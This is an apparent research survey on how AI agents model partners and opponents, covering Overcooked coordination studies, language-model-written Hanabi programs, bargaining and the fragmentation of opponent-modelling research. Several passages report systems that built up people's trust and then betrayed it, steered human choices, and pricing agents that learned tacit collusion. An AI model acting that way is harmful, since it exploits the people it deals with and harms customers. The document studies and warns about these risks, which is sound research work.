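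Agents trained by self-play, meaning only against copies of themselves, were beating experts at competitive games when Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a two-player zero-sum game, a human opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner may choose a plan that earns 8 if the partner does its part but only 1 if it doesn't.

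The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half the data to imitate the players. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent alongside this imitator, treating the imitator's actions as part of the environment. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a small population of agents that played each other.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent or testing its limits. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was just short of significant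 (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people who didn't. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

This agent had learned a good response to a typical recorded player, and had no separate model of the person it was playing with. The study is therefore evidence for training with realistic partners, and only indirectly for modelling partners during play. It also showed that a wrong model can hurt performance. A planner with an exact model of its simulated partner did well, but one that used a slightly different imitation model got stuck in loops.

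### Later results in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation. The imitator behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations.

Later work supports much of this explanation. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with 32 self-play partners, each saved at the start, middle and end of its own training. In a study with 114 people, this method, Fictitious Co-Play, scored higher than training with a human imitator, which scored higher than self-play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. With a simulated human, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the less-trained versions of its partners were left out of training. The comparison with the human imitator may be slightly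 unfair to human models, because the imitator learned from less data per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues had used.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the unfamiliar partners from training. They trained ten agents by self-play and then paired them with one another. In a second version, each agent still trained only with itself, but its games began from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

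| Kitchen | Agent with its own copy | Agents from separate training runs | Separate runs, with varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens posed no problem. In the other three, most of the loss disappeared once the agents had practised in unfamiliar situations, so Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination. These situations came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later tested, which probably made the improvement larger than it would be with real strangers. Still, the agents did not need to learn anything about their partners' intentions to improve.

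Agents that imitate people are an imperfect substitute for real people in such tests. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how these agents and real people divided the cooking and serving in their games, and found that the agents did not cover the full range of human play.

A study with 73 people gives more direct evidence for modelling. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied partners in thousands of automatically generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the game's next state, which depends on both its own action and its partner's. People scored higher with this agent than with five others in two kitchens it had never seen, and they rated it the most adaptable.

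Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's internal activity carried information about its partner's skill, and that this information became more accurate as a game went on. The agent also acted differently with different partners. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently counting on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to take the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

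Without the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with other artificial agents. The researchers didn't repeat that comparison with people. Predicting the next state also teaches an agent about kitchens as well as about its partner, so the experiment shows that prediction helped with artificial partners, but not how much of the benefit came from knowing the partner better.

### General ability or modelling?

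The strongest results of 2026 came from agents with no special method for modelling others. Gessler and colleagues had designed new kitchens with hidden recipes and limited sight, some of which require partners to settle on a convention during the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a program that would do well in these kitchens with programs that others had written independently. The models could test each program only against copies of itself.

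In the two kitchens that require a new convention, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 and 218 points when paired with programs from separate runs. Fictitious Co-Play, the best of the four earlier methods in the main comparison, averaged 6 and 23. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. These results probably aren't due entirely to familiarity with the benchmark, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method.

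More capable language models wrote better programs, so general ability clearly matters. But Chirra and colleagues also instructed the same models to write programs that would score as highly as possible when paired with a copy of themselves. The more capable models' programs then scored higher with copies, but lost more when paired with programs from other runs. Ability therefore made the programs better at whatever the models were asked to do, and the programs worked with unfamiliar partners because the models had designed them for that purpose.

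Some of the programs predict how a partner will respond, detect when the partner departs from a convention, and try to establish a new one. Nobody tested the programs without these features to see what they contributed. The language models may also have coordinated partly because they learned from similar text and so make similar choices, which would help less with a very different kind of partner.

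The bargaining experiment in the previous section comes closer to isolating the effect of modelling, because it added a simulation of the other side without changing the language model. The simulation helped reliably only when the offers were varied. Neither experiment measures what modelling adds when deployed agents buy and sell for real customers.

### Trust, promises and bargaining

Ad hoc teammates want the same outcome, but buyers and sellers, or countries negotiating over the climate, have goals that only partly overlap. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the most impressive results in multi-agent reinforcement learning come from pure competition or pure cooperation, and that learning robustly in these mixed cases is still unsolved.

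In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) name four capabilities that cooperation depends on: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding includes predicting how others will behave and inferring what they want and believe. They argue that understanding matters because agents that misjudge one another can miss an agreement that would benefit all of them, even if none is hostile.

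Trust is a simple example of why modelling others matters. Suppose one agent can lend another 10, which the borrower turns into 30. An honest borrower gives back 15, and a dishonest one keeps everything. The lender expects a profit only if it thinks the probability that the borrower is honest is above 2/3, because 2/3 of 15 is 10. If it wrongly puts the probability at 1/2, it refuses to lend. When the borrower is honest, the lender then misses a gain of 5 and the borrower misses a gain of 15.

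Threats and promises depend on similar estimates. Suppose a seller announces that it will reject any offer below 70. If the buyer knows the item cost the seller 40 and nobody else wants it, the buyer will expect the seller to accept 50 eventually and will offer no more. The announcement works only if the buyer believes the seller would really reject a lower offer, perhaps because the seller has a contract or a reputation to protect.

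The same estimates also help an agent cheat. A borrower that understands how a lender judges people can repay small loans until the lender offers a large one, then default on it. Dafoe and colleagues warn that research on cooperation may also improve the skills needed for deception and coercion.

### Who gains from better modelling?

When agents share a reward, one agent's extra knowledge can benefit them all. The teacher in the lever game uses what it knows to increase the pair's total reward. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies this kind of influence more generally, with a better-informed agent that guides its teammate towards the best joint result.

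When agents' interests conflict, a better model can increase the total gain or just move some of it from one party to another. Suppose the seller's cost is still 40 and each buyer values the item at either 60 or 100. The seller names one price, and the buyer accepts any price up to its own value. The table compares a seller that knows only how common each kind of buyer is with one that can tell which kind it is facing.

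| Share of buyers who value the item at 100 | What the seller can predict | Price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Only the shares | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| One quarter | Each buyer's value | 60 or 100 | 30 | 0 |
| One half | Only the shares | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| One half | Each buyer's value | 60 or 100 | 40 | 0 |

If a quarter of the buyers value the item at 100, the better model doesn't increase the total gain, and the seller's extra 10 comes from the buyers. If half of them value it at 100, the better model lets the seller sell to buyers who would otherwise have found the price too high. This raises the total gain from 30 to 40, but the seller keeps the whole increase.

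A buyer that models the seller equally well can still end up with a bad price. Knowing that the seller's cost is 40 helps only if the buyer can refuse a bad price and convince the seller that it will. A buyer that can credibly refuse to pay more than 50 gains at least 10. Each side's bargaining power therefore depends on its alternatives as well as its model of the other.

A weaker learner can end up worse or better off when it meets a better modeller. In the earlier examples, M-FOS's naive partner in the prisoner's dilemma would have done better by always defecting, while the naive partners in CleanUp-lite did better when exploited than when in constant conflict.

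### Steering people

People learn from rewards too, so a system that can predict their learning may be able to steer it. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested this in laboratory games. They trained a neural network to imitate how people's choices changed with experience, then used the network to train a second system by reinforcement learning. The second system could practise on the network for far longer than any volunteer would have played, and what it learned also worked on real people.

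In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the system tried to get them to prefer one. It had to make the same number of rewards available on each option. It learned to offer the unwanted option's rewards when it predicted that the person would choose the other one, so the person rarely saw them.

In another game, people decided how much money to entrust to the system. When the researchers trained it to maximise its own earnings, it built up people's trust and then betrayed it. When they trained it to make the two sides' earnings equal, it guided people towards fairer results. Both versions had a similar ability to model people, and the objective determined whether people benefited.

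Manipulating customers or voters is a large step from these games. The games were short and had few choices, and the system controlled the rewards, which a shop assistant or a chatbot usually can't do to the same degree. People in ordinary life can also leave, ask a friend or compare offers. But the experiment shows that a system can influence people without understanding them deeply, if it can predict how their next choice depends on what has just happened to them.

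### Collusion and other risks

Agents that model each other well can also harm people outside the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways multi-agent systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome they would all prefer. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

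Better models of others should reduce miscoordination, and may reduce conflict by helping agents find acceptable agreements. But they may also make collusion easier. For example, if two competing sellers each correctly predict that the other would match any price cut, they can keep prices high without communicating, at their customers' expense.

Preventing agents from building explicit models of each other would not be enough to stop them from colluding. In a 2020 study of simulated markets, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learning programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. The programs punished price cuts for a while and then gradually raised their prices again. They had learned how a rival's prices depended on their own, without representing the rival as an agent.

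Hammond and colleagues also list unequal information and commitment problems among the factors that make failures more likely. The ability to make commitments, like the ability to model others, can be used both to cooperate and to exploit. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually bind itself to a threat, and a threat is more profitable if the agent knows exactly how much its victim would give up to avoid it.

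### Rules and conventions as substitutes

A well-designed rule can remove the need to predict others. Suppose a bidder values an item at 70. In an ordinary sealed auction, where the highest bidder pays its own bid, it should bid just over 50 if it expects the best rival bid to be 50, and just over 20 if it expects 20. If its forecast is wrong, it may overpay or lose the item. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so the bidder can bid 70 whatever it expects its rivals to bid. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price, and might lose it an item it could have bought for under 70. Bidding more would change the outcome only if it won the item at a price above 70.

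Conventions do something similar for teams by letting each member interpret the others' actions. One example, from Stone's (2010) slides for *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, is a "locker room agreement" made before a match. Chirra and colleagues measured the value of such agreements in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Human players often agree beforehand on how to interpret the hints.

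The researchers asked language models to write programs that play Hanabi, with and without giving them a written description of one popular set of conventions. They then paired the programs with a bot that follows those conventions and with bots trained on records of human games. A perfect score in Hanabi is 25.

| Language model | Convention bot, without the description | Convention bot, with it | Human-trained bots, without it | Human-trained bots, with it |
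|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 |

The description raised every model's score with the convention bot by at least 5 points and nearly closed the gap between the weakest and strongest models. It made little difference with the human-trained bots, where two of the four scores fell slightly. A convention evidently replaces modelling only when the partner follows it too.

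Chirra and colleagues got higher scores by combining conventions with learning. They trained a neural network by self-play and rewarded it for choosing the same actions as one of the programs that followed the conventions. The network trained with GPT-6 Astra's program averaged 22.0 with the convention bot, more than the bot averages with a copy of itself, and 21.8 with the human-trained bots.

Rules work best when designers can foresee the situation, agents can tell whether others are complying, and agents gain nothing by breaking the rules. A traffic light usually meets these conditions, although a careful driver still watches for cars running red lights. The people who rescued the cyclist in the park had no rules to rely on and no time to agree on any.

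Institutions also shift some of the modelling from participants to whoever runs the institution. In a second-price auction, bidders can agree that all but one of them will bid very low. The auctioneer then has to decide whether the low bids reflect how much the bidders value the item or a secret agreement.

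## Is the area young, and why is it fragmented?

Research on predicting other players is nearly as old as game theory. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) begins its history in 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced game theory. George Brown published fictitious play in 1951, and John Harsanyi's work on types followed in 1967.

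AI researchers came to the problem by other routes. Albrecht and Stone trace plan recognition to work from 1978. It infers someone's goal and remaining steps from the steps taken so far, and by the mid-1980s dialogue systems used it to infer what users wanted. Chess programs were usually designed to play against a perfect opponent, but from 1983 some researchers looked for ways to exploit the limitations of real ones. Early models of "I believe that you believe" reasoning appeared in 1986. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier brought Brown's counts into multi-agent reinforcement learning.

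Even neural opponent models are older than deep reinforcement learning. In 2000, Davidson and colleagues used a neural network to model poker opponents. In 2007, Lockett and colleagues used one network to estimate which mixture of known strategies an opponent was using and another to choose the reply. Around 2016, researchers began to use deep reinforcement learning to train a network's model of its opponent together with its policy, as in DRON. LOLA followed in 2017, and Self Other-Modeling and ToMnet in 2018. By then there was enough of this work that *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) made "agents modeling agents" one of its four categories of research, alongside emergent behaviour, communication and cooperation.

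The area is young only if "the area" means neural agent models trained by reinforcement learning, which are about ten years old. Youth doesn't explain the fragmentation very well, because the older research was fragmented too. Nashed and Zilberstein reviewed decades of that research and describe a "persistent lack of consensus" even about what an opponent model should provide.

### Signs of fragmentation

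Albrecht and Stone looked at earlier surveys of agent modelling in negotiation, video games, simulated robot soccer, poker, human-robot interaction and trust. In their judgement, these surveys had few cited works in common, though they don't give a count. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had the same concern about "scattered sub-communities with little interaction". They also found that deep multi-agent reinforcement learning had no settled abbreviation. Other researchers used D-MARL, MADRL and MA-DRL, while Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used MDRL.

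A more recent example is a chapter by Reuth Mirsky, Matthew Taylor and William Yeoh in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They complain that multi-agent reinforcement learning disregards a large literature on agents that reason explicitly about one another's beliefs, desires and intentions. They propose a test in which a "leader" is either hungry or thirsty and a "follower" can bring it food or water. The follower would use an existing goal-recognition method to infer the leader's goal from its movements, then feed the result into its own policy. They expect this to speed up learning but report no results.

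In their 2018 paper on Self Other-Modeling, Raileanu and colleagues had already trained agents that inferred a partner's goal and used it as an input to their policy. The chapter's 31 references don't include that paper. The chapter is right that reinforcement learning researchers neglect older work, but it also omits some closely related work in reinforcement learning.

### Two classifications

Albrecht and Stone sort the methods into seven families. The last column below gives typical examples, since most families have spread beyond one community.

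| Family | What it predicts | What it assumes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | The probability of each action | The agent's choices fit a chosen form, such as a table of counts, and there is enough data to fill it in | Game theorists; poker and negotiation researchers |
| Type-based reasoning | The probability of each action | The agent follows a policy on a known list, or one close to it | Game theorists; ad hoc teamwork researchers |
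| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number such as the time of an attack | Earlier games are a good guide to this one | Video game and robot soccer researchers |
| Plan recognition | The agent's goal and some of its later actions | A library of plans or a model of the domain is available, and usually the agent doesn't know it is being watched | Dialogue system researchers |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action | The agent is rational and may be reasoning about others | Game theorists; multi-agent planning researchers |
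| Graphical models | The probability of each action | A graph can represent how the agent decides and what it prefers | Decision theorists in AI |
| Group modelling | The joint action, goal or plan of several agents | The members' choices depend on one another | Robot soccer researchers |

Nashed and Zilberstein cover only adversarial settings, and they classify whole systems rather than just models. They compare how a system gets its data, which learning algorithm it uses, and whether it makes predictions about one opponent, several or a whole team. They divide the learning algorithms into three groups. Discriminative methods assign a role or strategy from a fixed set of labels. Generative methods also assign a label, but use an explicit model of how agents pursue their goals. Policy approximation estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly.

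Policy approximation and policy reconstruction overlap, but they are not the same category. Albrecht and Stone put DRON and Lockett and colleagues' pair of networks under type-based reasoning, whereas Nashed and Zilberstein put both under policy approximation. Albrecht and Stone class case-based reasoning, which predicts from similar past situations, as policy reconstruction, while Nashed and Zilberstein put most of it under discriminative classification. Albrecht and Stone also treat group modelling as a separate family of methods, but Nashed and Zilberstein treat modelling a team as a choice about the level of abstraction, which a designer can combine with any learning algorithm.

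The surveys disagree about what counts as an opponent model. Albrecht and Stone include the Go program AlphaGo under policy reconstruction, but Nashed and Zilberstein leave it out because they consider its information about opponents only implicit.

Albrecht and Stone's classification is more useful for choosing a method, because it makes the assumptions about the other agent explicit. Someone building a complete system will get more from Nashed and Zilberstein's, which also covers turning raw data into something a model can use. In robot soccer, for example, someone has to decide whether a kick towards the goal that passed close to a teammate was a shot or a pass before any model can learn from it.

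### Different targets and assumptions

Research communities started with different problems, so they predict different things. A negotiation program may need to predict how much the other side cares about price, while a program for a strategy game may need to predict when its opponent will attack. Researchers also measure success differently. Even among methods that predict actions, the OMIS paper reports the percentage of correct predictions, Cao and colleagues report a percentage deviation from the opponent's action, and Xie and colleagues report a squared error in probabilities. These figures cannot be converted into one another.

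Nashed and Zilberstein argue that researchers should measure how well the whole system performs, since an opponent model is meant to help beat the opponent. They find that few papers do this and most report only prediction quality. Rewards would be easier to compare across methods than prediction quality, but only if the methods played the same game against the same opponents.

Researchers also make different assumptions about what the modelling agent can see and whether the other agent's behaviour changes. In Albrecht and Stone's list of work on policy reconstruction, 21 of the 29 entries assume the modelling agent sees every state and action, and 26 assume the other agent's behaviour is fixed. Nine of the 18 entries for type-based reasoning allow behaviour to change, partly because game theorists wanted to know what happens when every player is learning. Albrecht and Stone also note that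 definitions of "changing" behaviour differ between papers.

Neural methods also need different information, which makes them hard to compare. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues note that ToMnet, MeLIBA and OMIS need to see the other agents' observations or actions during play, whereas LIAM and their own system, MIX, need them only during training. To include MeLIBA and OMG in games with hidden information, they had to restrict both methods to what the agent itself could see. This was the only fair way to run the comparison, but the versions they tested differed slightly from the original designs.

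### Clashes of terminology

These papers use several names for the agent that builds the model. Albrecht and Stone call it the "modelling agent", Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues call it the "ego-agent", and Cao and colleagues call it the "self-agent". In Nashed and Zilberstein's survey, it belongs to the "controlled team". Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also use "opponent" for an agent that the ego-agent must work with to lift the heavier food in a foraging game.

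The word "intention" also has several meanings. In plan recognition, it usually means a goal or a plan. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues use it for whatever an embedding represents about the other agents. Under this definition, MeLIBA represents an opponent's intention through the opponent's actions, OMG represents it through a future state of the game, and even a prediction of the modelling agent's own rewards can represent another agent's intention.

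The clearest naming clash is SOM, which stands for Self Other-Modeling in Raileanu and colleagues' 2018 paper and for Structured Opponent Modeling in Cao and colleagues' 2026 paper. Cao and colleagues describe ten earlier methods in their review of opponent modelling, but not Self Other-Modeling. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, also in 2026, use SOM to mean Self Other-Modeling.

The lack of common tests is a more serious problem than these clashes, which a careful reader can resolve with a glossary. Without common tests, readers can't tell how two methods would have compared under the same conditions.

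### No common test

The table compares the experiments behind four systems from 2024 to 2026. The last row is Petran and Edelkamp's model of a rival forager's destination.

| System | Games | Opponents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMIS (2024) | Predator-prey, foraging, Overcooked | Ten policies trained for the paper, and unseen ones from the same procedure | DRON, LIAM, MeLIBA and others |
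| MIX (2026) | Kuhn poker, predator-prey, foraging, football | Scripted poker players, predators and foragers trained for the paper, football's built-in players | LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG, no model |
| Structured Opponent Modeling (2026) | Number guessing, a water auction, a word game with secret roles | Language models using various prompting methods | The same prompting methods |
| Heatmap model (2026) | Foraging in fog | Three scripted foragers | The same network without the heatmap |

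Structured Opponent Modeling shares no game, opponent or baseline with the other three. Cao and colleagues chose to focus on language-model agents, so their comparison shows which prompting method works best, but not whether a language model with a graph predicts an opponent better than a small network trained on thousands of games.

Games with the same name can be quite different, so OMIS and MIX may be harder to compare than their shared games (predator-prey and foraging) and methods (LIAM and MeLIBA) suggest. The foraging grid is 20 by 20 with limited sight in the original LIAM experiments, but 9 by 9 and fully visible in the MIX experiments. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also changed a standard football exercise by moving two defenders in front of the attacker. In poker, they put dozens of hands into each episode and showed the agent its opponent's card from the previous hand, so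 that it had something to learn from. These changes all have good reasons, but they make the scores harder to compare with those in other papers.

The opponents matter at least as much as the rules. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues took from OMIS the idea of rewarding opponents for behaving differently from one another, but they trained the opponents one after another instead of in rotation. They varied the size of this reward to create groups with no, low and high diversity. The high-diversity group's reward was set to 0.001 in foraging and 0.01 in predator-prey, so the labels don't share a scale across the two.

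These choices affected which method performed better. In foraging against familiar opponents, OMG did as well as MIX when the opponents had little or no diversity, but worse when their diversity was high. If the researchers had tested only similar opponents, they would have found no reason in this game to prefer MIX, their own method.

Cao and colleagues' results also depend on the mix of opponents. In number guessing, their method won more games on average than K-level reasoning, the best alternative. But against a plain language model, K-level reasoning won 84% of games and their method won 80%, a difference well within the variation they report. Most of the advantage came from other opponents, especially a group that switched between prompting methods. Against that group, their method won 64% of games and K-level reasoning won 42%. The average weights seven kinds of opponent equally, and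 nobody knows how common each would be in practice.

Tuning can also affect the results. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tuned the policy-learning settings on an agent without an opponent model and used them for every method. They tuned the settings shared by the modelling methods on LIAM. This avoids giving MIX an obvious advantage, but they acknowledge that tuning each method separately could change the margins.

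Competitions avoid part of the problem, because entrants don't build their own opponents. In RoboCup, the annual robot soccer competition that Nashed and Zilberstein use as their main example, every team plays against other people's robots. But a team may win because its robots are faster or kick more accurately, so the result is weak evidence about its opponent model. A better test of modelling would hold constant the rules, what each agent can see and every part of the agent except its opponent model, and would use opponents that an independent group had built and kept hidden.

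### Attempts at unification

Nashed and Zilberstein propose a common formula for describing what an opponent model does. In slightly simplified notation, every method estimates

P(O_future | O_past, C_past, C_future, E_past, E_future, K, T),

where O is the state of the opponents, C the state of the team that the modeller controls, and E the state of the environment. K is expert knowledge, and T is knowledge carried over from similar games. To describe a particular method, a researcher removes whatever the method ignores and states how many opponents it covers and how far ahead it predicts.

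This makes some hidden assumptions easy to spot. For example, many methods leave out C_future, so they predict that opponents will act the same way whatever the modelling team does next. Nashed and Zilberstein call this assumption "somewhat dubious", and it is wrong for an opponent that reacts to the team.

The formula is less general than they suggest, because MIX's most influential component in two of four games predicts the agent's own future rewards, not the opponents' state. The formula also describes what a method predicts but not how to test whether the prediction is useful.

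The 2024 textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer probably does more to help researchers communicate day to day. It presents game theory, reinforcement learning and neural methods in one notation, so a student can see that joint action learning and neural agent models address the same problem. But the book is about multi-agent reinforcement learning, and agent modelling is only one of its subjects. It can't do the same for researchers in plan recognition or automated negotiation, who have their own textbooks and conferences.

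In his 2026 paper on machine theory of mind, Cuzzolin starts from psychology and neuroscience and describes the existing strands of research as "rather disconnected". He argues that past attempts were only partial because researchers chose a technique in advance and lacked a formal definition of the problem. As a basis for such a definition, he sets out principles that a machine theory of mind should satisfy. For example, the model should keep updating throughout its life, and an agent with no evidence about someone should begin by simulating them with its own reasoning.

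These principles may correctly describe how people understand one another, but they have a drawback as a way to unify the research because they assume answers to questions that the competing methods are meant to settle. Beginning with oneself, for example, is the central assumption of Self Other-Modeling, and it works badly when the other agent is very different. Cuzzolin also expects approaches that learn only once to fail, but many of the neural models in earlier sections have fixed weights after training and adapt only through their memory of the current game. Albrecht and Stone's looser definition of an agent model covers all of these methods, so researchers can decide between them by experiment.

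Meetings may reduce fragmentation more than definitions do. The workshop behind *ToM4AI 2025* attracted more than 50 submissions and over 150 people from psychology, neuroscience, robotics and AI. Researchers at such a meeting can learn about work they would otherwise have missed, though attending doesn't commit them to a shared test.

### The case for specialised methods

Some of the fragmentation is useful. Albrecht and Stone accept that a designer who wants the best performance should use the structure of the particular problem. When two agents negotiate over the price, size and colour of a car, for example, researchers often assume that a deal's value to the other side is a weighted sum of the values of its parts. The modelling agent can then learn a few weights from the offers it receives, which is much easier than learning an arbitrary policy. The same assumption would be useless in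 poker, where the main difficulty is that the cards are hidden.

Simple specialised models can also do better than general theories. Nashed and Zilberstein describe 2017 work by Kar and colleagues that used groups of decision trees to predict poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In practice, such models often outperformed more complicated game-theoretic ones. A park ranger deciding where to patrol doesn't need a model that also works in other domains.

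This is a good argument against looking for one best method, and the MIX results support it, but it is a weaker argument against common tests. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues could show that the best target depends on the game only because they tried all four targets in all four games. When researchers test a method only on the problem they designed it for, nobody can tell whether its success comes from the method or from the expert knowledge built into it. Nashed and Zilberstein raise this problem with case-based reasoning. When such a system makes a wrong prediction, researchers can rarely tell whether the fault lies with the general approach or with the similarity measure written for that one game.
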